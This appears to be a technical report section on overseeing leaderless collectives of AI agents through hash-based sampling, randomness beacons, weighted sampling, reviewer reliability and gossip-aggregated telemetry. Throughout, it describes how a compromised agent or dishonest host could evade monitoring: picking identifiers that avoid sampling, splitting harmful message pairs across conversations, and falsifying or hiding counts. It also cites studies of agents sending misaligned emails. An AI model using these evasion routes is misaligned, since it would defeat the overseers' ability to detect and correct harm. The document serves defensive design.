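The comparison favours whole-flow sampling, because Mai and colleagues gave every method the same number of flows rather than the same number of packets. When random sampling kept one packet in 100, the whole-flow sample contained about 8% of all flows, and so roughly 8% of the packets. But whole-flow sampling still found more surges when the shares of traffic were similar: at the lowest rate, it found 13 with about 1.5% of the traffic, while random packet sampling found six with 1%. Most of the surges consisted of small flows, which smart sampling and sample-and-hold were designed to neglect. On another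 trace from the same provider, those two methods kept more than half of all packets at the 1-in-100 setting, so even a large sample can miss surges if it is badly chosen.

Sampling single packets could also make innocent traffic look suspicious. One detector searched for port scans, in which a computer tries many addresses to see which ones respond. It counted a flow as a failed connection if it contained only one packet, a request to connect. Sampling one packet in 10 reduced many normal connections to that one packet, and the number of false alarms tripled. *Impact of Packet Sampling on Portscan Detection*, by Mai, Sridharan and colleagues, examined this problem separately. Sampling whole flows produced very few false alarms. Similarly, a person who reads one agent's message "go ahead and delete them all" without the rest of the conversation could mistake a harmless request for a harmful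 one.

Some measures withstand packet sampling better than others. *Evaluating the Impact of Traffic Sampling on AATAC's DDoS Detection* reports that in an earlier study by Brauckhoff and colleagues, which used traffic containing the Blaster worm, a detector based on entropy (a measure of how evenly traffic is spread) worked well at every sampling rate they tried.

The unit an overseer counts also affects how common a problem appears. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents ran competing businesses and sent each other 2,583 emails. A classifier judged 12.6% of the emails misaligned, for example because they contained false claims. But 75% of the agents sent at least one such email in a given run, and such emails occurred in all 20 simulations.

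### Choosing the same conversations without a coordinator

Overseers can read a whole conversation only if every host that carried part of it sets its part aside. In an orchestrated group, one server could choose the conversations and tell the hosts. Hosts in a leaderless collective can get the same result by each applying the same rule:

1. The harness that starts a conversation gives it a random identifier, and every harness copies the identifier into each later message of that conversation.
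2. Each host puts the identifier through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The host scales the number to lie between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below 0.005, the host sets the conversation's messages aside for the overseers.

All hosts make the same choice without exchanging messages about it, and about 0.5% of conversations qualify. Hosts can also use different thresholds. A host that can spare less storage could use 0.002, and everything it kept would also be in the other hosts' samples.

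By 2010, Google's internal tracing system covered nearly every program on the company's servers. The record of one request, called a trace, could be scattered over thousands of machines. To decide which traces to store centrally, the system hashed an identifier that all the pieces of a trace shared, so it kept or discarded each trace as a whole.

The internet standard *Techniques for IP Packet Selection* (Zseby, 2009) describes the same idea for routers, under the name trajectory sampling. Routers hash the parts of a packet that don't change in transit, so either every router on its path selects the packet or none does. Engineers can then reconstruct the path and spot loops or losses. Agents, however, usually summarise or rephrase a text before passing it on, which would change the hash at each step, so a collective needs an identifier that travels separately from the text.

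Deciding which messages belong to one conversation is harder for agents than for routers. If an agent can start a new conversation for the second half of a harmful pair, the two halves are sampled separately, and overseers again catch a pair only once in 200 days. A harness could prevent this by making each follow-up task inherit the identifier of the task that led to it. But an agent may work on several tasks at once and carry what it learned from one into another. If its messages inherited the identifiers of everything in its context, conversations would merge until most of the collective's traffic belonged to a few enormous ones, and nobody seems to have a good rule for separating them.

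### When agents can predict the selection

Asking each agent to pick some of its own messages at random would be simpler, but language models are bad at this. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send a random 1% or so of customer requests to a person for review. In one batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol picked 17, a seemingly acceptable number, but all were among the 18 requests whose identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this and could choose identifiers could avoid review. In a similar batch, the other three models picked none, two and four requests instead of about ten.

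Telling the models not to use the identifier or any other field made things worse, because they then picked nothing. They did much better with a random number supplied from outside, which they followed in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those numbers required a review, so the test is weak evidence that models would reliably carry out rare selections. Ordinary code can compare a number with a threshold, so overseers have no reason to use a model for this.

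Hash-based selection has a similar weakness if agents choose their own identifiers. When the hash function and threshold are public, an agent can calculate in advance whether an identifier would lead overseers to read the conversation, and discard it if so. Since 99.5% of identifiers are not selected, the agent would seldom need a second try. Zseby warns that hiding the threshold is not enough, because an attacker can still construct many items that the sampler will all select or all ignore.

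Goldberg and Rexford (2007), in *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions for Packet Sampling*, define secure sampling as giving every item the same chance of selection, regardless of what its sender does or what was selected before. They recommend mixing a secret key into the hash and changing the key whenever senders may have learned something about past selections. All samplers must change it at about the same time, or they will choose different items. This suits a company that owns all its routers, but in a leaderless collective, all 1,000 hosts would need the key, including the compromised agent's host, and one dishonest owner could give it to everybody.

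A safer method, which needs no secret, is to fix the messages first and then draw the random number in public. The US standards agency NIST runs a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh, signed random value about once a minute. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists as one aim preventing auditors from biasing a selection and the people they audit from knowing it in advance. Brandão (2021) points out in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that a public audit also needs a precise rule for turning the value into a selection. Otherwise somebody could look at the value and then pick a convenient rule.

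Karamuk and colleagues built a protocol of this kind, NoCherry, for organisations that want to prove they disclosed a random sample of private data. The organisation computes a fingerprint of each item, which hides the content but no longer matches if the content changes. It signs the list of fingerprints and registers it with several independent servers. A beacon produces a new value every three seconds, and one produced after registration determines which items the organisation must reveal. Any item the organisation doesn't provide counts as failed. The selection is unbiased as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and not enough of the beacon's operators collude to control it.

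Overseers could adapt this to the example collective. Once an hour, each host would register fingerprints of all messages it had sent or received, and then hash every conversation's identifier together with the next beacon value. NoCherry also mixes the registered list into the draw, but the hosts would have to leave it out because their lists differ and would lead them to select different conversations. At 67 bytes per message, a host would register only about 13 kilobytes a day. A computer needed only a fifth of a second to process 100,000 items, which is the number of messages the collective handles in a day.

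Two kinds of cheating remain possible. A host could leave a message off its list. NoCherry alone can't detect this, but in the collective the message should also appear on the other party's list, so both hosts would have to hide it. A host could also register several lists and present the one that turned out best for it. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sampling rate of 10%, a cheating host escapes detection 35% of the time with one list and 88% of the time with the best of five. They propose that servers accept only one list under each agreed name, for example one per host per hour, and that the auditor ask the servers directly which list that was.

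Any scheme that samples interactions after they happen can only find harm that has already occurred. It also requires every host to store its messages until the sample is drawn, but at 100,000 short texts a day this is not a serious burden.

### Choosing some messages more often than others

Overseers usually know something about where harm is likely, but giving every message an equal chance of being sampled ignores that knowledge. In stratified sampling, they divide the messages into groups and take a fixed number from each, such as one message per agent. In risk-weighted sampling, they read more from the groups that seem more dangerous.

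Suppose 2,000 of the day's 100,000 messages concern payments or passwords, and overseers read 250 of these and 250 of the rest. If 80 of the 100 harmful messages in failure A are among those 2,000, the overseers will find about ten of them and are almost certain to find at least one, compared with a 39% chance under simple random sampling.

But about 2% of the messages they read would now be harmful, when the true share is 0.1%. To correct this, they weight each message by one divided by its chance of selection. A risky message had a one in eight chance, so it counts as eight messages, while an ordinary one counts as 392. Concentrating on risky messages makes harm easier to find, but it also makes the total harder to measure, because the weighted total is right on average but not on any particular day. On 19 days out of 20, the overseers find no harmful message in the ordinary group and estimate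 a total of about 80. On the other day they find one and estimate about 470.

Google's tracing system at first recorded one request in 1,024, because recording every request slowed web searches by 16%, although at one in 16 the delay was too small to measure. A pattern that occurs 3,000 times has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a one-in-1,024 sample. This rate was enough for busy services, where a notable pattern would occur thousands of times. It could miss important events on quiet services, so the engineers began to replace the fixed rate with a target number of traces per unit of time. The system stored the sampling probability with each trace so that later analysis could make the same correction by weighting the traces. An agent collective with one or two messages a second is a quiet service by these standards. It can record every message, and its overseers need to limit only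 how many they read.

*Head-based* sampling selects which requests or conversations to keep as they begin, before their outcomes are known. *Tail-based* sampling selects them after they end, using the complete record. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) explains that engineers adopted tail-based sampling because some traces are much more useful for diagnosis than others. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that in a benchmark system for booking train tickets, the most common 24% of paths through the services produced 82% of all traces. A common path therefore had on average about 14 times as many traces as a rare one, so a random sample would mostly repeat the common paths and miss many of the rare ones.

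*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists signs that an agent's transcript deserves a closer look. These include error messages, runs that almost reached their limits, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found an unintended shortcut. The paper also advises reading extra transcripts from rare but important categories.

*Trace Sampling 2.0* goes further by proposing to keep selected parts of a trace instead of keeping or discarding all of it. This may work well for finding slow software, but in failure C the discarded part could contain the other half of the pair.

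Tail-based selection is awkward without a central node, because no host sees how a whole conversation ended. To work around this, each host could keep its messages for a day. A host that detected an error or an alert would send the conversation's identifier to its peers in that conversation, which would save their own parts and pass the identifier on. Each host would need a quota on how many conversations it could flag, because a dishonest host could otherwise flag thousands of harmless ones and use up the overseers' time.

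All these methods fail for conversations that never look interesting. The pairs in failure C cause no errors and set off no alerts, so a purely tail-based sample would have no chance of including them, and no weight can correct for a chance of zero. Smart sampling had a milder form of this problem. The same kind of weights made its estimates of total traffic unbiased, but it missed 20 of the 21 surges at the 1-in-100 setting. Overseers should therefore reserve part of their reading for conversations chosen at random. If they spent half their time on these, they would read about 12 a day and catch a pair from failure C on about 38% of days.

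### How reliably reviewers judge what they read

The formulas assume that a reader who sees a harmful message recognises it. Several 2026 studies measured how much reviewers of agent transcripts agree, and the results vary widely depending on the question asked.

People agree fairly well when judging single messages. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), two people judged whether one message from an agent broke a given rule or accepted a planted falsehood, without seeing the earlier conversation. They agreed on 87.5% of 120 items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, both people had been told which rule or falsehood to look for, and an overseer of failure B would not know what to look for.

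Model judges can match human judgments of whole transcripts if the criteria are concrete. For *iOSWorld* (2026), four people graded 128 runs in which an agent operated a phone, and each agreed substantially with a model judge (kappa of at least 0.64). In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 randomly chosen runs by coding agents. Model judges agreed strongly with the majority on local questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant working out the combined effect of all its actions across a long log.

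This makes failure C harder to detect, because reading whole conversations is the best way to catch a linked pair but requires the kind of judgement at which the model judges did worst. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Two model judges examined 360 runs to determine why robot teams had failed. They agreed well on whether information had reached the robots that needed it. They also agreed 80% of the time on whether a robot had reasoned wrongly from the information it had, but chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, so kappa was only 0.17.

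A model judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. One judge in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of cases. In a check of 50 emails in the study of emails between businesses, all three model judges found fewer misaligned emails than a person did. That person had also written the definitions, so the check mostly shows that the judges applied them less strictly than their author did.

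Having two people read every message to catch such errors is usually a poor use of overseers' time when the aim is to find harm. Suppose each reader recognises 80% of harmful messages. In failure A, reading 500 messages once gives a 33% chance of finding the compromised agent in a day. If two people read each message independently, they recognise 96% of the harmful ones but can cover only 250 messages, and the chance drops to 21%. It is still worth reading a small random share of messages twice, because otherwise the overseers would not know whether their readers recognise 80% of harmful messages or 30%.

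## Aggregate behavioural telemetry

People can read only a sample of the messages, but software can count things in all of them. Aggregate telemetry is the counts, rates and distributions that this software computes across many agents. It suits failure D, the slow shift in behaviour, because no single message in that failure is wrong.

### What the hosts count

The harness on each host can count its agent's messages and tool calls each day. It can also count how often the agent refuses a request or escalates a decision to a person, measure how closely its messages resemble the ones it receives, and record which agents and outside services it contacts. A jump in message volume may mean agents are stuck in a loop. A fall in escalations may mean they have stopped asking for permission, and a rise in similarity may mean they are copying one another.

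*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes between detection based on explicit signals like these and monitoring in which a language model interprets the content in context. Explicit signals take far less time to process. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which collected telemetry from live agents using real tools, measuring one step took a median of 0.67 milliseconds. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, Gemma 4 took 9.5 seconds to judge one message, about 14,000 times as long.

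Suppose each harness in the example collective counts "unapproved actions", the messages in which its agent reports having done something without asking a person first. These normally make up 2% of messages, or about two per agent per day. The overseers want to know the rate for the whole collective.

### Averaging without a collector

Every host could send its tally to one server, but that server would be a new central node. Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke (2003), in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information*, analysed protocols in which the hosts compute the answer among themselves. Their push-sum protocol works like this:

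1. Each host starts with a value, which is its own count, and a weight of 1.
2. In each round, it halves both numbers, keeps one half of each, and sends the other halves to a peer that it picks at random.
3. It adds whatever it receives to what it kept.
4. Its estimate of the average is its value divided by its weight.

Suppose four hosts, P, Q, R and S, have counts of 12, 0, 4 and 0, so the true average is 4. In the first round, P and R both send to Q, Q sends to R, and S sends to P. Q starts with 0 and receives 6 from P and 2 from R, so its value becomes 8. Its weight becomes 1.5, because it keeps 0.5 and receives 0.5 each from P and R. In the second round, P and Q send to S, R sends to P, and S sends to R. In the third round, P and Q exchange halves, and so do R and S.

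| Value ÷ weight = estimate | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 ÷ 1 = 12 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
| After round 1 | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 8 ÷ 1.5 = 5.33 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 0 ÷ 0.5 = 0 |
| After round 2 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 4 ÷ 0.75 = 5.33 | 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 | 7 ÷ 1.5 = 4.67 |
| After round 3 | 4 ÷ 0.875 = 4.57 | 4 ÷ 0.875 = 4.57 | 4 ÷ 1.125 = 3.56 | 4 ÷ 1.125 = 3.56 |

The values in every row add up to 16 and the weights to 4. *Dynamic Approaches to In-Network Aggregation* (Kennedy, Koch and Demers, 2008) calls this conservation of mass. A consistent snapshot taken mid-round would show the same totals if it included the messages in transit. Because nothing enters or leaves, the estimates can settle only on the true average. The weights correct for some hosts receiving more than others.

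Every host ends up with an estimate of the average, so an overseer needs access to only one host and can check its estimate against a second host's. Multiplying the average by the number of agents gives the total. If the number of agents is unknown, the hosts can count them by running push-sum again with a value of 1 at every host and a weight of 1 at one host and 0 at the rest, as Jesus, Baquero and Almeida (2011) explain in *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms*. To get the rate of unapproved actions per message, each host can start with its number of unapproved actions as the value and its number of messages as the weight.

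Kempe and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed is of the order of

log n + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ),

where n is the number of hosts, ε is the error that the overseers will tolerate, and δ is the chance they accept of missing that target. Doubling the population therefore adds only a constant number of rounds. According to a bound in *Low complexity convergence rate bounds for the synchronous gossip subclass* (2023), the squared error shrinks by slightly more than half per round when any host can contact any other, so 20 rounds reduce the typical error about a thousandfold.

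Agents in the example collective can contact only ten fixed peers. *Weighted Gossip* generalises the method to any connected network, and its hosts don't have to work in synchronised rounds. If the links are random, a similar calculation gives about 95 rounds for the same thousandfold reduction. Those rounds would take under two minutes at one a second. They require 95,000 messages, nearly as many as the agents themselves send in a day, but each contains only two numbers.

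Hosts could instead pass their counts up a tree to a root. Jesus and colleagues note that this gives an exact answer efficiently when nothing fails, but that one broken node or link can cut off everything below it. Push-sum tolerates such failures better, but they can still make its result wrong. If S disappears after round 2, its value of 7 and weight of 1.5 are lost, and the other three hosts converge on 9 ÷ 2.5 = 3.6, although their own counts average 5.33.

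Kempe and colleagues assume that a host detects when its message fails to arrive and takes back the mass it sent. This does not recover other hosts' mass when the host holding it disappears. Kennedy and colleagues suggest restarting the calculation at regular intervals, which would suit a daily tally. For networks whose members change constantly, they also propose that every host mix a small fraction of its original count back in each round. This makes the influence of departed hosts fade but leaves a small permanent error.

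### Distinct items and silent hosts

Adding up tallies gives the wrong answer when several hosts have counted the same thing. If 300 agents contact the same outside server, the tallies add up to 300, but the overseers may want to know that there was only one server.

Kennedy and colleagues describe a compact record, called a sketch, that ignores repeated addresses. A host hashes each server's address into a string of random-looking bits, finds the position of the first 1, and marks that position in its sketch. The first 1 is in the first position for half of all addresses, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth, and so on. Hosts merge their sketches by keeping every mark that appears in either one, so a repeated address changes nothing. If the first R positions all have marks, the agents contacted about 2ᴿ ÷ 0.77 different servers. When R is 10, the estimate is about 1,300. A single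 sketch is imprecise, so hosts divide the addresses among many sketches and average the results.

Hosts can also reduce traffic by reporting only when something unusual happens. Jesus and colleagues describe filters that discard updates that would change the result by less than an agreed tolerance. Local thresholds work similarly. If the overseers want an alarm when the collective exceeds 5,000 unapproved actions a day, each of the 1,000 hosts can report only when it counts more than five, because the total can't pass 5,000 unless some host passes five. On a normal day about 16 hosts pass five by chance, and nobody has to check the total until one does.

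Having hosts stay silent until they exceed a local threshold works less well for small changes. Catching a rise from 2,000 to 2,300 a day would require a threshold of 2.3 per host, which about a third of hosts exceed on any normal day. Local thresholds are therefore better suited to large limits, such as a ceiling on spending, than to detecting failure D.

### A shift that no single host can see

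Failure D raises the rate of unapproved actions from 2.0% to 2.3%, or from 2,000 to 2,300 among 100,000 daily messages. If messages are independent, the daily count has a standard error of √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 44, so the rise is 6.8 standard errors, far too large to be chance. A single agent's expected daily count rises from 2 to 2.3, while chance alone moves it by about 1.4. A host that looked only at its own agent would need about 1,000 days to gather as much evidence as the whole collective provides in one day.

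| Failure | Effect on the collective's rate of unapproved actions | A measure that shows it better |
|---|---|---|
| A: one compromised agent | Up by about 98 messages, or 2.2 standard errors | The highest count at any host |
| B: a spreading false claim | None | Similarity between texts |
| C: 20 agents sending harmful pairs | None | Traffic within groups of agents |
| D: a slow shift everywhere | Up by 300 messages, or 6.8 standard errors | This one |

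An average is a poor measure for failure A because it dilutes one agent's behaviour among 1,000. The maximum is much better because the highest count at any host is about 7 or 8 on a normal day, and the compromised agent would push it to 100. The maximum is also easy to share by gossip, because each host only has to store the largest number it has received, and receiving the same number twice doesn't change the result.

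For failure B, a similarity measure could show that about 900 messages repeat the same claim after three steps, but not that the claim is false, since true news spreads the same way.

Failure C changes no count if the harmful messages replace ordinary ones, but it may leave a trace in who contacts whom. Suppose all ten peers of each of the 20 agents are within the group, which gives 100 links, and traffic on each link rises from 20 to 24 messages a day. That rise is less than one standard error on any single link, but nearly nine for the whole group. However, the overseers would have to know which group to add up. There are more than 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20, and a search through all of them would find many with equally striking totals by chance. The overseers could narrow the search to densely connected groups, but the agents in failure C need not form one.

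### How long to wait before raising an alarm

In practice the rate would probably not jump to 2.3% overnight. A standard method for catching smaller or more gradual changes is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses from day to day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

Here zₜ is the number of standard errors by which the count on day t exceeds its normal level, and k is an allowance that the program subtracts each day so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. If the sum S falls below zero, the program resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

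Suppose the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, reaching 2.3% after a month. Each day adds about 0.23 standard errors to the excess. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, and ignoring random variation, S stays at zero for two days, reaches 1.2 on day 5 and 3.1 on day 7, and passes 4 on day 8, when the rate is still only 2.08%.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The table gives approximate averages for k = 0.5 and a lasting rise of one standard error, which would bring the rate to 2.04%.

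| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 days | 6 days |
| 4 | 340 days | 8 days |
| 5 | 940 days | 10 days |

Each step adds about two days of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. With h = 4, even failure A would set off the alarm in about three days on average. If the overseers tracked 20 independent measures this way, they would get a false alarm about every 17 days, compared with the thousands a day that a sentinel might raise. But an alarm about a rate doesn't identify any message or agent, so the overseers would still have to sample conversations to find out what had changed.

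Accumulating evidence over time helps most when a fault lasts. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compared a detector that uses evidence from earlier steps with one that doesn't, on 1,002 runs with planted faults. The detector with memory caught 9 percentage points more of the faults when at most three steps remained after the fault began, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. These faults were in individual agents' runs, but the same reasoning applies to populations, where a daily count would reveal an hour-long campaign only after it had done its damage.

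### What Moltbook shows about normal behaviour

All of these calculations need a normal level to compare against. In the example collective, every agent sends 100 messages a day, which is unrealistically uniform. Moltbook, the social network for agents, gives a better idea of what real populations look like.

Activity on Moltbook is extremely unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone contributes equally, to 1, where a single participant does everything. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.84 for Moltbook and 0.47 for human communities on Reddit. The most active 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of the content on Moltbook and 13.5% on Reddit. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) examined a 60-day period in which the median agent posted three times and the busiest posted 10,235 times, or about once every eight minutes.

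Measured inequality also depends on what researchers count. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for posts, 0.93 for comments and 0.99 for upvotes. Its figure for comments is uncertain because the researchers could retrieve at most 100 comments per post.

Medians and rates are safer measures than averages for overseeing such a population, because an average may describe only a few agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that activity approximately follows a power law with an exponent of 1.70. A pure power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite mean, so the average number of posts per agent would jump whenever a still busier agent appeared.

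Rates also have problems when a few agents send most of the messages. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) uses a formula for the effective number of authors, 1 ÷ Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the share of the content that author i wrote. This number is 1,000 for the example collective, but it would fall to about 43 if 1% of the agents sent 47.7% of the messages, as on Moltbook, and the others sent equal shares of the rest.

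Suppose each agent's rate of unapproved actions also varies by one percentage point from day to day because its tasks change. If all agents are equally active, these fluctuations mostly cancel and the rise in failure D is still 5.5 standard errors, but it is only 1.9 if activity is as unequal as on Moltbook. The overseers could recover much of the lost precision by weighting every agent equally, though agents that send only a few messages would then add noise.

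*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Any alarm based on the volume of the first weeks would soon have been useless.

Other properties were more stable. Posts attracted new comments at a rate roughly inversely proportional to their age, and this held for posts from seven different months. The time until a post's last comment also followed nearly the same distribution every month. The distribution of comments per post at launch, however, did not fit the full period. Overseers may therefore do better to measure how activity unfolds than how much of it there is, but they have to test each measure over several months first.

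Spam can also distort a baseline. De Marzo and colleagues found that 0.8% of posts held about half of all the comments they had stored, because bots had flooded those posts. They identified a post as flooded if fewer than half of its comments had unique text, or if the number of different authors was less than a fifth of the number of comments. Both of these aggregate measures can detect flooding without interpreting the comments.

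### Predicting normal behaviour from single agents

Overseers of a new collective have no history to calculate a baseline from. They might instead test single agents in advance and predict how a population of them would behave. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* with 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent learned only how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it.

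First they measured a single agent's response, f(m, k), which is the probability that it shares a post when m of the k accounts it follows have done so. They put each combination to the model 200 times. An agent gets another chance to share whenever one more of its contacts does, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

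This formula, combined with an existing theory of how things spread on networks, predicted how far a post would travel and how many agents had to share it at the start before it took off. The predictions mostly matched full simulations in which a language model made every decision, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

The predictions failed when they did not account for how many contacts each agent had. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When it saw the same fraction, 20 of 100, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. On networks with large hubs, using one average response for all agents gave errors of 17 to 38 percentage points in the predicted final reach of a post. The error disappeared on networks where every agent had the same number of contacts.

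That helps the overseers of the example collective, where every agent has ten peers. For each message, they would have to measure only the ten responses from f(1, 10) to f(10, 10), which takes 2,000 queries. A message that spread much further than predicted would then deserve a closer look. They couldn't reuse the measurements for other messages, though. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts.

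Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone, because populations develop conventions and biases that their members didn't have. This conflicts less than it seems to with Baumann and Starnini's position. Baumann and Starnini call the agreement they found expected, because their agents made a yes-or-no decision, had no memory, and reacted only to the post and the two numbers in the prompt. All the agents also ran on one small model. The conventions that Lee and colleagues describe emerge from repeated interaction, which a test of a single agent without memory can't reproduce. Measured responses are therefore a reasonable starting baseline for simple, repeated decisions, but overseers should replace them with observations as soon as these are available.

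### Hosts that lie, and privacy that hides them

Push-sum does not verify what hosts report, so a single false report can shift the result without limit. In failure D, a host could hide the entire rise to 2.3% by falsely reporting 15,000 extra harmless messages. The collective would then seem to have 2,300 unapproved actions among 115,000 messages, or exactly 2.0%.

That particular lie is easy to catch because the host's ten peers know roughly how many messages they exchanged with it. In general, overseers can use statistics that extreme reports barely affect, such as a trimmed mean that leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of reports. One liar can then move the average count per agent by less than 0.01, while failure D raises it by 0.3. Twenty liars acting together could still hide about a third of that rise.

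The median is even harder to manipulate, but in this case the daily median does not show the shift. Because counts are whole numbers, the median agent reports two unapproved actions a day both before and after it. Overseers would have to use weekly totals, where the typical count rises from 14 to about 16.

Medians are also harder to compute without a centre. Jesus and colleagues classify the median as non-decomposable, meaning hosts can't compute it by merging partial results, as they can with sums. Leaving out extreme reports at the start doesn't protect push-sum from a host that later alters the numbers passing through it. A collective of 1,000 agents is small enough to avoid both problems. Each host could sign its daily count and pass it on until every host had all 1,000 reports and could compute any statistic from them. Signatures would also expose a host that gave different counts to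 different peers, once those peers compared the signed reports.

This makes every owner's figures public, which companies may refuse to accept. Secure aggregation keeps the figures private. In a simple version, two hosts agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. If P has a count of 12, Q has a count of 0 and the secret number is 7, they report 19 and −7. The total is still 12, but neither report reveals anything on its own. The secret numbers also hide false counts, because nobody can trim extreme counts without seeing them.

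One remedy is for each host to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden count lies within a plausible range, such as 0 to 100. Another is to aggregate in small groups. If the collective splits into 50 groups of 20 agents, the overseers see 50 totals and can take the median. A false count can distort only its own group's total, and no individual count becomes public. Failure D still raises the median by about five standard errors in a day.

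### Baselines that drift

Normal behaviour changes for harmless reasons too. Owners give their agents new tasks, and a supplier's update to a shared model can alter every agent overnight. Overseers need to adjust the baseline to prevent such changes from causing false alarms, but if they adjust it continually, they may miss the slow shift they are looking for. For example, if the rate rises by 0.01 points a day, today's rate is only 0.04 points above the average of the past seven days. That gap is less than one standard error, and it stays that small however long the drift continues. Overseers should also compare the rate with the rate on a fixed date, and change that date only after somebody has found out why the rate moved.

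Reid and colleagues recommend in their 2026 framework that organisations measure their own agents against an internal baseline to recognise drift in the agents even as the environment changes. Overseers could, for example, give some agents the same test tasks every month. If agents start asking for approval less often on these tasks, the agents have changed, but if the rate changes only in real work, the work may have changed instead. These tests would miss changes that appear only when agents interact, so overseers would still need the collective's own telemetry.

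### The population-scale monitoring gap

The discussion so far applies only if all hosts share their counts. In practice, each organisation usually sees only its own agents. It can observe everything they do and still miss a pattern across organisations that they are part of, which Reid and colleagues call a population-scale monitoring gap.

The example collective shows how much this weakens detection. If ten organisations own 100 agents each, failure D raises each one's daily count from 200 to 230, or about two standard errors, which is suggestive but could easily be chance. An owner of ten agents would see a rise of 0.7 standard errors. If the ten organisations added up their counts, the rise would again be 6.8 standard errors.

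Current rules do little to bring such data together. The Australian Government's technical standard requires its agencies to monitor both individual agents and the whole agentic system, but an agency can do that only for systems it runs. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), major regulations and standards generally make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system mainly responsible for monitoring it, using the operational data they can access. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that the infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale is not being built fast enough, though regulators assume that companies already have it.

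Reid and colleagues propose two remedies for organisations that accept common rules. The first is to make participants report incidents to one another, which would help when a failure spreads between organisations but becomes visible in only one of them. Legal duties to report AI incidents are still narrow in scope and fragmented across jurisdictions, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, for example, makes both providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems report serious incidents, but for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk it obliges only the providers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, concludes that many security incidents will remain hard to understand unless reports cover how agents delegated work, what they kept in memory and how they interacted.

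Incident reports would not reveal failure D, however, because no organisation experiences an incident. The second remedy, shared monitoring, addresses this by combining data from all participants. It could use push-sum or grouped totals so that companies would not have to show their figures to competitors.

In open environments, where participants have no common rules, Reid and colleagues find that no operator has the necessary vantage point. They mention two early-stage approaches, monitoring among volunteers and statistical detection from partial data. If the owners of a random half of the agents took part, failure D would still show up in their combined counts at 4.8 standard errors in a single day. But volunteers are not a random sample. Owners who agree to share telemetry may be the ones who supervise their agents most carefully, and the rate among their agents could stay at 2.0% while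 it rose everywhere else.

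## Reading and editing the shared medium

Overseers need consent from many owners to collect telemetry from many hosts. If the agents also use a shared medium, overseers may need only its operator's consent, and they can write to the medium as well as read it.

### Coordination through traces

Biologists use the word stigmergy for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. A foraging ant lays a scent trail on its way home, and other ants that find the trail follow and strengthen it, without signalling to each other directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as the equivalents for language-model agents.

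*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarises Heylighen's general theory, in which stigmergy has four parts: an agent, a medium, a trace the agent leaves in the medium, and a rule that links traces to later actions. Overseers who control the medium can change the traces and the medium itself, for example by giving each agent a separate store. The rule depends on the agents' model and prompts, which may belong to somebody else.

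*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem et al., 2026) tested whether agents coordinate this way without being told that others exist. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to a shared store, which the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation, so neither agent could finish without a number that only the other could work out. Both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private store instead, the two never both submitted the right answer.

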